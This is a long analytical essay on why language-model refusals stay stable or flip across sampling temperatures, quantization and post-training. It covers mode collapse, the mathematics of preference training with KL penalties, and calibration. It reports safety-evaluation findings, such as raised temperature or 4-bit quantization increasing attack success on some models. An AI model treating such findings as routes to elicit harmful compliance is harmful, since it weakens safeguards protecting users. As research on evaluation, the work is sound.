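Quantization also disturbs a model's scores without changing the request. In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit version had the same or a lower attack success rate. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature likewise reduced safety mostly in vulnerable models. This is what one would expect if some models simply have larger gaps between their scores for refusing and complying, since a large gap protects a decision against any small disturbance. On Prasad and Pal's index, the combined effect of quantization and temperature was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

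Temperature can affect model families differently, and an average across families can hide the difference. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared T = 0 with T = 0.7, averaging over five seeds. Every Llama-based configuration had a higher average harmfulness score at T = 0.7, while temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) sampled fewer prompts many more times. The main experiment used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, and drew up to 100 responses per prompt from GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. As the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, the average failure rate stayed roughly flat for three of the models and fell from about 8% to about 3% for GPT-OSS 20B.

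Most of the five-point drop in GPT-OSS's failure rate between T = 0 and T = 0.8 comes from fewer gibberish responses, so it doesn't show that the model refuses more reliably at higher temperatures. Broadwater counts a response as a failure if it is harmful, doesn't explicitly refuse a harmful request, or is gibberish. At T = 0, 6.1% of GPT-OSS's responses were gibberish and only 1.7% were harmful or failed to refuse. Even if that 1.7% fell to zero at T = 0.8, at least three of the five points would have to come from a decline in gibberish. Greedy decoding can trap a model in a loop of repeated text, which Broadwater's judge would label as gibberish, and a little randomness can break the loop.

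For Gemma 3n, temperature affected the failure rate much less than the choice of prompts did. In a preliminary run, the rate rose from 5.5% at T = 0 to 7.6% at T = 1. On the 90 prompts of the main experiment, which did not overlap with the preliminary ones, it was 19.5% at T = 0. Most of those failures were responses that hedged, changed the subject or offered a general framework without saying no. Counting only harmful content as failure would have given a rate of 5.4%.

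### Why averages and single prompts give different verdicts

A reader of these studies could conclude either that temperature barely affects refusal or that it makes refusal unreliable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that both can be true of the same data. They argue that "attack success rate" refers to several different quantities, depending on how a study combines the responses to each prompt. For example, one study may draw a single response per prompt and average the results, while another may draw many and count the prompt as a success if any of them is harmful.

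In their own test with 100 harmful prompts, the single-response average was mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but individual prompts' success probabilities spread out greatly as the temperature rose. The average hid this because decreases on some prompts offset increases on others, as in the earlier example with gaps of +1 and −1. Such changes don't offset each other in a measure based on the most harmful of many responses, because a prompt that becomes slightly more likely to elicit compliance raises the measure, while one that becomes slightly less likely may still produce one compliant response.

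The prompt-level results are the relevant ones for the argument about values. Saying that a model has a value against helping with poisonings is a claim about what it does each time it receives such a request, and the average refusal rate can stay steady while responses to individual requests change.

Flip rates rise with the number of responses per prompt, even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time and complies 5% of the time. The chance of seeing both outcomes is 9.5% with two responses, 22.6% with five and 64.2% with twenty. Larsen's rate of 23.6% for Llama at T = 1 comes from five responses per prompt, so it is comparable with Prasad and Pal's 53.0% only if they drew the same number. The stability index is less affected, since additional responses mainly make it more precise.

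Most safety tests draw one response per prompt, so they cannot detect whether a model flips between refusing and complying. Larsen checked how often a single response from Llama matches the majority label among five. It matched for 98.7% of prompts at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. Using three responses raised the T = 1 figure to 94.8%. One response per prompt is adequate for estimating an average over hundreds of prompts, but at T = 1, a common default, it gives the wrong label for about one prompt in ten.

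In Broadwater's paper, Gemma 3n received a safety score of 0.978 out of 1 with three responses per prompt at T = 0. With a hundred responses per prompt at the same temperature, Broadwater found the 19.5% failure rate and concluded that shallow testing understates risk. More responses uncover failures on more prompts, and the share of prompts without any failure fell for all four models. But more responses should not systematically lower the average score. The labels from the larger run, scored on the same scale, give Gemma about 0.88, so something other than the number of responses must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the way the judge applied its criteria.

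### Large commercial models

All four of Larsen's models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and Larsen warns that larger or closed models may behave differently. Few published studies measure how refusal in closed models changes with temperature. Broadwater included GPT-4o, and Libert and colleagues tested Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 in their insider-trading scenario, but none of these is a current frontier model.

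In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested whether a model that has just refused a large request becomes more willing to grant a smaller one. To prepare, Jordan put 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then drew four new responses to every refused prompt outside the most harmful group. Jordan left all sampling settings at the providers' defaults, so the new responses measure how repeatable refusals are at one setting.

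The refusals were highly repeatable. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 15.0% of the refused prompts produced both a refusal and a non-refusal among the new responses. Most of the prompts came from over-refusal tests, which collect harmless requests that look dangerous, so one might have expected less consistency. The figures are not directly comparable with Larsen's, because Jordan selected prompts that a model had already refused once and counted only responses on which two judges agreed.

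A model could again repeat its refusals because its outputs vary little in general. Jordan's main experiment used 60 questions asking a model to single out an institution for criticism. GPT-5.6 Sol gave exactly the same final reply in 23.3% of comparisons between repeated runs, which Jordan takes as a sign of nearly deterministic default sampling. The figure was 6.9% for GPT-5 mini and below 0.7% for the seven models from Anthropic and Google. A steady refusal from GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be weak evidence about refusal in particular.

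However, the low figures for the other models do not mean that their outputs are varied. If two runs agreed on each successive token 98% of the time, they would produce identical 200-token replies in only 1.8% of comparisons. Exact repetition is therefore a sign of a concentrated distribution, but its absence in long replies does not rule one out.

Another difficulty with commercial systems is that the model may not have produced the refusal. Providers often run a separate classifier that blocks some requests or responses, and to a user, a block can look much like a refusal. Jordan logged these blocks separately from refusals that the models wrote. On one over-refusal benchmark, the classifier accounted for 73.7% of Claude Opus 5's refusals.

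A classifier that reads only the request makes its decision before the model samples any tokens, so the model's temperature cannot affect it. Counting the classifier's blocks as refusals can make the refusal rate look much more stable across temperatures than the model's own behavior is. With the proportions Jordan found, if a higher temperature halved the model's own refusals, the total would fall by only 13%. Larsen avoided this problem by running open models directly, without a provider's classifier. Anyone repeating such a sweep through a commercial interface would need to record the blocks separately, as Jordan did, before attributing a flat curve to the model.

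## How post-training narrows what a model says

Post-training makes a model's outputs less varied on almost every kind of task researchers have tested, from news summaries to random numbers. Researchers usually call this loss of variety mode collapse. It matters for refusal because a model that gives steady answers about everything will also give steady refusals. The mathematics of preference training predicts part of the narrowing in terms of sharpening and tilting.

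### The discovery of mode collapse

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Conjecture, 2022), by a researcher writing as janus, takes its term from a failure of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. janus compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Asked "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave very similar replies each time, saying that there is no one answer, and many of the tokens had probabilities above 99%. Little changed at 1.4. At 1.9, the replies stayed close to the usual answer but soon hit a nonsense token and became incoherent. Raising the temperature let the many unlikely tokens derail the replies before it made other sensible answers much more likely.

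janus rejected others' suggestion that training had only lowered the model's effective temperature, partly because the base model and text-davinci-002 favored different numbers when picking a random one between 0 and 100. The base model slightly favored 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Lowering the base model's temperature would have made 42 even more likely.

janus originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the post's title, but added a correction after learning from several credible sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. It found more collapse in this model than in RLHF models, some of which had higher entropy than their base models. Gwern's remark that collapse makes the temperature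 setting useless fits what janus saw at T = 1.4. However, *Generative AI mode collapse* presents the problem mainly as a side effect of preference learning, and supervised fine-tuning can evidently cause it too.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that if each prompt has one target reply, supervised fine-tuning best meets its objective when the model gives that reply a probability of one. A model trained on a single stock refusal for each harmful request would, in the limit, give that refusal at any sampling temperature.

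### What a reward and a KL penalty produce

Preference training usually has two aims. It raises the average reward r(x,y) that replies y to a prompt x earn from a model of raters' preferences, and it keeps the trained model π close to a reference model π_ref, often the model from which training started. The objective to maximize is

Σ_y π(y|x)·r(x,y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_y π(y|x)·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

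To find the best π, set the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero, with a constant λ to make the probabilities add up to one:

r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(y|x) and collecting the constants into a factor that rescales the total gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

This is the only maximum because the objective is strictly concave, as a short proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes.

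Suppose that every refusal of a request earns one reward and every compliant reply another. The log-odds gap between refusing and complying then becomes

g_post = g_ref + (r_refuse − r_comply)/β

This is pure tilting, with κ = 1 and s equal to the difference in reward divided by β. If the reference model has a gap of −1, the reward for refusing is 0.7 higher than for complying, and β is 0.1, then s is 7 and the gap rises to 6, the same as for the tilted assistant in the earlier comparison. Halving β doubles s, which raises the gap to 13. At T = 2, the refusal rate is 99.85% with a gap of 13 and 95.3% with a gap of 6.

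The two models in this example were trained on the same raters' judgments of the same replies. One model's refusals are far more stable across temperatures because an engineer chose a smaller β for it. The reward may reflect good reasons for refusing, but β is set independently of those reasons, and a temperature sweep measures the combined effect of the reward and β.

### When raters prefer typical text

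The formula contains no sharpening so far. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add some by arguing that raters favor familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and judge easily processed text to be more truthful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues use a base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a reply is, and write the reward as

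r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α·log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the reply's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias toward typical text, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt and so drops out when the probabilities are rescaled. Putting this reward into the solution turns the bias term into a power of π_ref:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1+α/β)·exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

The exponent sharpens the reference model's distribution, while the exponential tilts it toward replies with higher true reward. For any two individual replies, κ is 1 + α/β and s is the difference in true reward divided by β. Any positive α makes κ greater than 1 and therefore sharpens the distribution.

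*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

However, among equally correct replies, the more typical ones may also be clearer or better organized, in which case part of α measures a sensible preference. The amount of sharpening is also uncertain. With β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 would give an exponent of 6.7, but the fit used log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. If "per token" means an average, the equivalent α is only 0.0057 for a 100-token reply, which gives an exponent of about 1.06, and 0.057 for a ten-token refusal,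 which gives about 1.6.

When several replies are equally useful, the exponential is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* compares this to temperature scaling, though the power applies to whole replies and not to each token. That difference matters for refusal because a stock refusal can gain probability over answers that are spread across many wordings. In the earlier example of a base model with one stock refusal and ten different answers, an exponent of 2 raised the refusal rate from 40% to 81.6%. Raters' taste for familiar text could raise the rate in the same way even if no rater preferred refusal. On a plainly harmful request, raters presumably do prefer refusal, and tilting probably explains most of the increase. Typicality seems more likely to matter for borderline requests and for the wording of refusals, which would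 help explain why so many begin with the same few words.

### Whether the penalty prevents collapse

Without the KL penalty, a model maximizes the objective by putting all its probability on the replies with the highest reward. An earlier analysis, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, therefore credits the penalty with preventing collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* reaches a similar conclusion, noting that the solution with the penalty gives some probability to everything the reference model could have produced.

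GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, disagree. They divide the solution for one reply, a, by the solution for another, b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b))·exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Small differences in reward become exponentially large differences in probability. The paper gives β = 0.001 as an example of weak regularization. At that value, if one reply earns 0.01 more reward than another, its probability relative to the other grows about 22,000-fold. When two replies earn the same reward, training leaves their ratio unchanged at any β. If the reference model produced one correct solution 99 times as often as another, so does the trained model. Collapse is then the correct solution of the objective, and a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably. The paper instead changes the objective by raising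 the reward of good outputs that the reference model rarely produces, which increased variety without reducing quality.

The two positions are compatible, because a probability can be too small to matter in practice without being zero. For refusal, a higher temperature can make compliance much more likely. With a gap of 10, a model complies about once in 22,000 attempts at T = 1 and about once in 150 at T = 2.

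Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how collapse develops during training without a penalty. In their idealized model, the probabilities p_i and p_j of two outcomes change according to

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

The advantage a is an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Suppose a model refuses with one wording 40% of the time, refuses with another 20% of the time, and complies the other 40%. Refusing earns 1 and complying earns 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and both wordings have an advantage of 0.4. The right-hand side is 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08, so the more common wording becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both earn the same reward. Sinha and colleagues call collapse unavoidable, but in their equation it starts only if rewards differ. If every outcome earned the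 same reward, all the advantages would be zero, and only random noise in training could change the outcomes' relative probabilities.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Real training stops well before it reaches these theoretical limits, so how much diversity is actually lost has to be measured. Olmo 3 is well suited to this because its developers released checkpoints, or saved copies, from every stage of post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics and story writing. They drew 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the outputs' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

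Three lines of models start from the same base model. Think models reason at length before answering, and Instruct models answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity:

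| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came during fine-tuning, when it imitated about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's narrowed checkpoint, used a wider range of sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. DPO then removed much of the remaining diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine when and how sharply a model narrows. This is plausible, but the two lines also differ in format and starting point, and nobody has yet varied the data alone.

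On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Training that changed accuracy so little could be expected to leave variety largely intact, so the 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't reduce variety.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they compared only correct outputs. The remaining share was 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming benchmark and less than 10% on another. The narrowing from refusal training can be divided in a similar way. Removing harmful compliance resembles removing wrong answers, and developers intend this form of tilting. The sharpening account concerns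 the narrowing among replies that would all have been acceptable.

Narrowing doesn't always favor correct answers. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, choosing the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than greedy decoding because the models converged on the misconception.

Models with little diversity on one task tended to have little on the others, which supports the idea of a general narrowing that would also affect refusal. However, none of the 15 tasks measured refusal. Post-trained models also often used more varied words to convey more uniform content, which complicates the inference. On story prompts, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting identical replies, as Jordan did with GPT-5.6 Sol, can therefore miss much of the narrowing.

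On PRISM, a collection of prompts on contested values, Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity, but a classifier still judged that its outputs tended to contradict one another. So outputs can become much more alike while the model's position continues to vary. If the same holds for harmful requests, a general loss of variety doesn't guarantee consistent refusal.

### Preferences without reasons

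Random numbers offer a cleaner comparison with refusal, since no number between 1 and 30 is a better random choice than any other. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random integer and calculated the probability of every possible answer directly, by adding up the probabilities of its spellings, so the results contain no sampling error. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models that gave usable answers, the tuned model was further from an even distribution. An even choice among 30 numbers has an entropy of 4.91 bits. These seven pairs show the range, with entropies converted from Ansari's figures:

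| Model | Base entropy (bits) | Tuned entropy (bits) | Base favorite | Tuned favorite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.83 | <0.01 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.71 | 0.15 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.94 | 0.31 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.85 | 2.12 | 22 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.85 | 2.70 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.87 | 3.74 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.82 | 4.61 | 17 | 17 |

The tuned Gemma 3 4B gives 17 a probability of 0.9996. The log-odds gap between 17 and all the other numbers combined is 7.8, compared with 6 in the refusal examples. At ordinary temperatures, the model would pick 17 as reliably as a well-trained assistant refuses to help with a bomb, even though there is no reason to prefer 17. This is a direct counterexample to the claim that only a value could make an answer so stable.

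Uniform sharpening alone doesn't explain these results, because it cannot change which complete answer is most likely, and that answer changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. Gemma's base model gave 17 slightly less than an even share. Ansari also found that base models chose round numbers about as often as others, while tuned models almost never did. Tuning also strengthened an existing tendency to avoid the first and last numbers, making it nearly absolute.

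The base models saw two worked examples before the question, while the tuned models saw a chat format with the answer already begun, so some changes of favorite may come from the prompt. Many base models also spread probability so evenly across the answers that a slight tilt could have changed the favorite. Janus's observation about 42 and 97 now has much firmer support, but the evidence supports a mixture of tilting and sharpening.

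Post-trained models differ greatly in how narrow their outputs are. SmolLM2 is an exception to the general pattern because it lost only 0.21 bits in tuning, so a steady refusal from a model like it would need a more specific explanation than one from Gemma.

### What a narrowed model can still represent

A model that gives only one answer may still contain information about the others. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls at T = 1, it chose A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave the right percentages. Across five tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 when the model sampled and 0.03 when it described the distribution (0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap).

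The gap between the two highest scores ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. With a gap of 14, a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the provider's limit was 2, where the favored option would still have a probability of 99.9%.

Jang and colleagues also compared base and tuned models from three families. The average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, which fits the corrected account of text-davinci-002. In OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had ordinary pretraining on trillions more tokens, was slightly closer to the target than its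 base model, so additional training doesn't cause the problem by itself.

In a small check, Jang and colleagues swapped the target to 30% A and 70% B, and GPT-4o switched from always choosing A to always choosing B. Its output had almost no entropy but still depended on the relevant part of the instruction. A refusal with equally low entropy could likewise depend on the harm in a request.

Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned three models toward one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. As training continued, the models increasingly chose the trained side even when told to answer from the other side, and in most of these cases they could no longer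 identify which answer belonged to that other side. Training can thus produce a tendency that generalizes across topics as a value would, while also making the model less responsive to reasons for answering differently.

### Refusal before post-training

Post-training may only have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, while chat models refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models already distinguished between the two kinds. The increase on harmful requests was also selective, since an equal push toward refusal on every prompt would probably have raised the rate on harmless requests too.

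Selective tilting could do this. Typicality bias could also do it by sharpening the distribution over whole responses, if a base model already has a fairly likely stock refusal only for harmful requests.

The base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B often refused in much the same language as their chat versions, as we would expect if training had strengthened existing replies. LLaMA 1 7B refused briefly and bluntly, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long, moralizing refusals. In that pair, training seems to have introduced new replies, which requires tilting. But LLaMA 1 7B was also a weak model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, so the contrast may partly reflect a difference in ability.

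The contrast may also reflect differences in pretraining data, since only LLaMA 1's web data predate ChatGPT. Commenters on the post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that the pretraining data of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instruction examples and text generated by earlier Qwen models. Similarly, according to Gwern's page, models without RLHF imitate ChatGPT's mode-collapsed style because so much text online now comes from ChatGPT.

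This blurs the line between sharpening and tilting. Suppose that OpenAI's raters rewarded refusals, that ChatGPT's refusals spread across the web, and that another company's base model learned to predict them. The tilt from OpenAI's training is then part of the new model's g_base. If the second company's post-training only sharpens, comparing its base and chat models will show no tilting, even though the refusals originated in OpenAI's raters' rewards. Whether a base model refuses also depends on whom it is predicting. One commenter said it would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

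An informal experiment avoided some of this contamination by using moral views that chat assistants don't normally express. The experimenter fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Mistral base model on 6,000 exchanges: 45% were ordinary questions and answers, 45% expressed Catholic beliefs without refusing anything, and 10% were refusals for non-moral reasons, such as an unclear question. The model then refused about 80% of roughly 40 requests that conflict with Catholic teaching and 8% of unrelated requests. A model trained without the non-moral refusals refused only about 17% of the conflicting requests.

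The internet contains many examples of Catholics refusing to do things, so the experimenter repeated the test with an invented religion that worships grass and forbids, among other things, bread made from a single grain. After training on twice as many exchanges, the model refused about 60% of requests that broke the religion's rules. Some of its failures came from getting the doctrine wrong. In one case, it gave a recipe for single-grain bread, apparently treating it as something the religion favored.

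In terms of the gap, this is tilting, since training made the model likely to refuse on grounds that no earlier text could have taught it. The tilt came from combining two things the model had learned separately, what the religion holds and how to decline a question, rather than from examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. A simple trained response pattern, in which the model reacts to requests like those that training paired with refusal, cannot account for that. The tests were small and used another language model as judge, and commercial assistants are trained directly to refuse. The result shows that refusals can follow from views a model has learned to express, but it does not show how much of an ordinary assistant's refusal arises this way.

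## Calibration, and refusal after entropy is restored

A post-trained model's narrow outputs may be justified, since a model that has learned more chemistry should put more probability on the right answer to a chemistry question. Calibration is the match between the probability a model gives an answer and how often answers given that probability are right. It helps to distinguish justified confidence from sharpening alone. It also gives an estimate of how much post-training has sharpened a model, and so of how high a temperature sweep must go to restore the base model's variety.

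### Calibration as a gauge of sharpening

If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m/N)·|accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 70 are right, the calibration error is 0.20.

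Pretraining encourages good calibration because its objective is best met when predicted probabilities match real frequencies. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight Pythia base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All had calibration errors below 0.1 when predicting the next token of ordinary text. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter base model was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, but calibration got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

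Kadavath and colleagues then ran what they call a quick experiment on models trained from these base models with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. The trained models looked very poorly calibrated, but sampling at T = 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. In a choice between two options, that temperature lowers a confidence of 90% to 71% and one of 99% to 86%. Because the base models were well calibrated and sampling at T = κ cancels uniform sharpening, the result suggests a κ of about 2.5 for the trained models on these questions.

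Kadavath and colleagues note a similar pattern in earlier work on gender bias, where models trained with human feedback scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. So even on a measure with moral content, sharpening could explain much of the apparent effect of training. They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot correct.

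If refusal is sharpened by the same factor, sweeping the assistant's temperature from 0 to 1 is equivalent to sweeping the base model's from 0 to only 0.4. A sweep to 2, the highest setting many commercial interfaces allow, reaches the equivalent of 0.8. Larsen's sweep and Prasad and Pal's both stopped at 1, so neither would have reached the base model's spread at temperature 1. However, the factor was estimated from answer letters in models from 2022, and it may not apply to refusals in a current model.

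Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration most. According to a later paper on restoring calibration, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 was the first to observe that it deteriorates after training with human feedback. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the damage to an earlier stage, instruction fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on two sets of instructions and responses: Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Calibration generally worsened as fine-tuning went on, and Alpaca harmed it more, perhaps because its examples are so alike. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on Alpaca caused no significant further loss.

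This agrees with the Olmo 3 study, in which fine-tuning removed most of the variety in one line of models. But Zhu and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They found that LoRA also protected calibration during fine-tuning, so their result may be due more to LoRA than to reinforcement learning.

### What temperature does not repair

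More recent measurements suggest that uniform sharpening explains only part of the miscalibration. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, took four models that had been through preference training and compared two repairs. One was to choose the temperature that minimized the calibration error on a validation set. The other was to fine-tune the model briefly on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers. The table gives the calibration error on new questions from the same sources, in percentage points:

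| Model | After preference training | With the best temperature | After brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu version) | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

Changing the temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the error. On science questions from a different source, the improvement ranged from 12% for OLMo 2 to 74% for Vicuna. A single temperature for all questions evidently describes only roughly what post-training did to these models.

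Xiao and colleagues chose the four models because they were badly calibrated. They mention that Meta's post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated, so preference training doesn't always produce severe overconfidence. Larsen included that version among the models whose refusals he measured. General overconfidence is a less plausible explanation for its low flip rate at T = 0 than it would be for the same rate in the Tulu version.

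Tilting would explain why some error remains. In the earlier equation, the assistant's log-odds gap is κ·g_base + s. Sampling at T = κ divides this by κ:

(κ·g_base + s)/κ = g_base + s/κ

Sampling at T = κ cancels the sharpening but leaves a shift of s/κ. For example, a base model with a gap of −1 refuses a request 26.9% of the time. If post-training has κ = 2.5 and s = 7, the assistant's gap is 4.5, so it refuses 98.9% of the time at T = 1. At T = 2.5 its gap is 1.8, and it refuses 85.8% of the time. No higher temperature would bring back the base model's 26.9%, because temperature never moves a two-way choice past 50%.

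Raising the temperature also does not undo sharpening that acted on whole responses, because a decoder applies temperature one token at a time. Restoring a model's entropy therefore does not restore its base model. This helps with the question about refusal, because any preference for refusing that remains after the sharpening is gone must come from something else.

### What a calibrated refusal could mean

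Calibration requires something to compare a model's probabilities with, such as the answer key to a multiple-choice test. Some refusal decisions have no answer key, because people disagree about whether an assistant should quote song lyrics or explain how to pick a lock.

One option is to treat a refusal as a prediction that the request is harmful and check it against the labels in a safety test. If a model is calibrated, 90% of the requests it refuses in 90% of samples are labeled harmful. This is easy to compute, but the result depends on the labelers' opinions about what is harmful.

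Another option is to compare the model with the spread of human judgments. A calibrated model would then refuse a request in 70% of samples if 70% of people thought it should refuse. Xiao and colleagues explain overconfidence after preference training in similar terms. A trained model's preference for the winning reply in a pair typically exceeds the share of people who prefer that reply, and the tendency to put nearly all the probability on one option then carries over to multiple-choice questions.

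The solution for preference training with a KL penalty shows how large this excess can be. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer refusal of a borderline request. Reward models usually set the difference in reward to the log-odds of the raters' preference, which is 0.85 here. If the reference model is evenly split and β is 0.1, the gap after training is 8.5 and the model refuses 99.98% of the time. With a β of 1, it would refuse 70% of the time, like the raters. The overconfidence comes entirely from tilting, because κ is 1, so poor calibration against human opinion is not, on its own, evidence of uniform sharpening.

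Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, show one way to make such measurements, although they study opinion surveys, not refusals. They had six language models answer survey questions as members of particular groups, such as Democrats or residents of a given country, and compared the probabilities of the models' answers with each group's real distribution. On a scale from 0 (one answer has all the probability) to 1 (all answers are equally likely), people's answers had an average entropy of 0.75 and the models' answers only 0.32. When the models instead wrote out the percentages they expected, the average entropy was 0.85, slightly more spread out than real opinion.

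Raising the temperature brought the models' answers only a little closer to human opinion. For Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1 on one set of American survey questions, the average distance from human opinion fell from about 0.61 at T = 0 to 0.47 at T = 2, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Raising the temperature could not correct cases where a model favored a different answer from the one most people gave.

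For refusal, researchers could ask a few hundred people whether an assistant should answer each of a set of requests, then compare the share who say no with the model's refusal rate. Nearly everyone would presumably want a request for nerve gas refused, so a refusal rate close to 100% would be well calibrated. Opinion on copyright requests is probably divided, so the unstable refusals that Larsen found there might be closer to human judgment than steady refusals would be, even though they look like a defect when measured by flip rate.

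Comparing a model's responses with the spread of human opinion is a way to measure overconfidence, but making the model refuse in the same proportion as people would often be a poor policy. A committee that votes six to four against releasing a document does not release it to four in ten applicants. A developer may reasonably want a model to treat everyone who makes the same request alike, even where people disagree about how it should respond. A steady refusal of a divisive request is overconfident as a summary of opinion, but it can still rest on a value or on a rule that somebody chose for good reasons.

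### Matching the entropy of the base model

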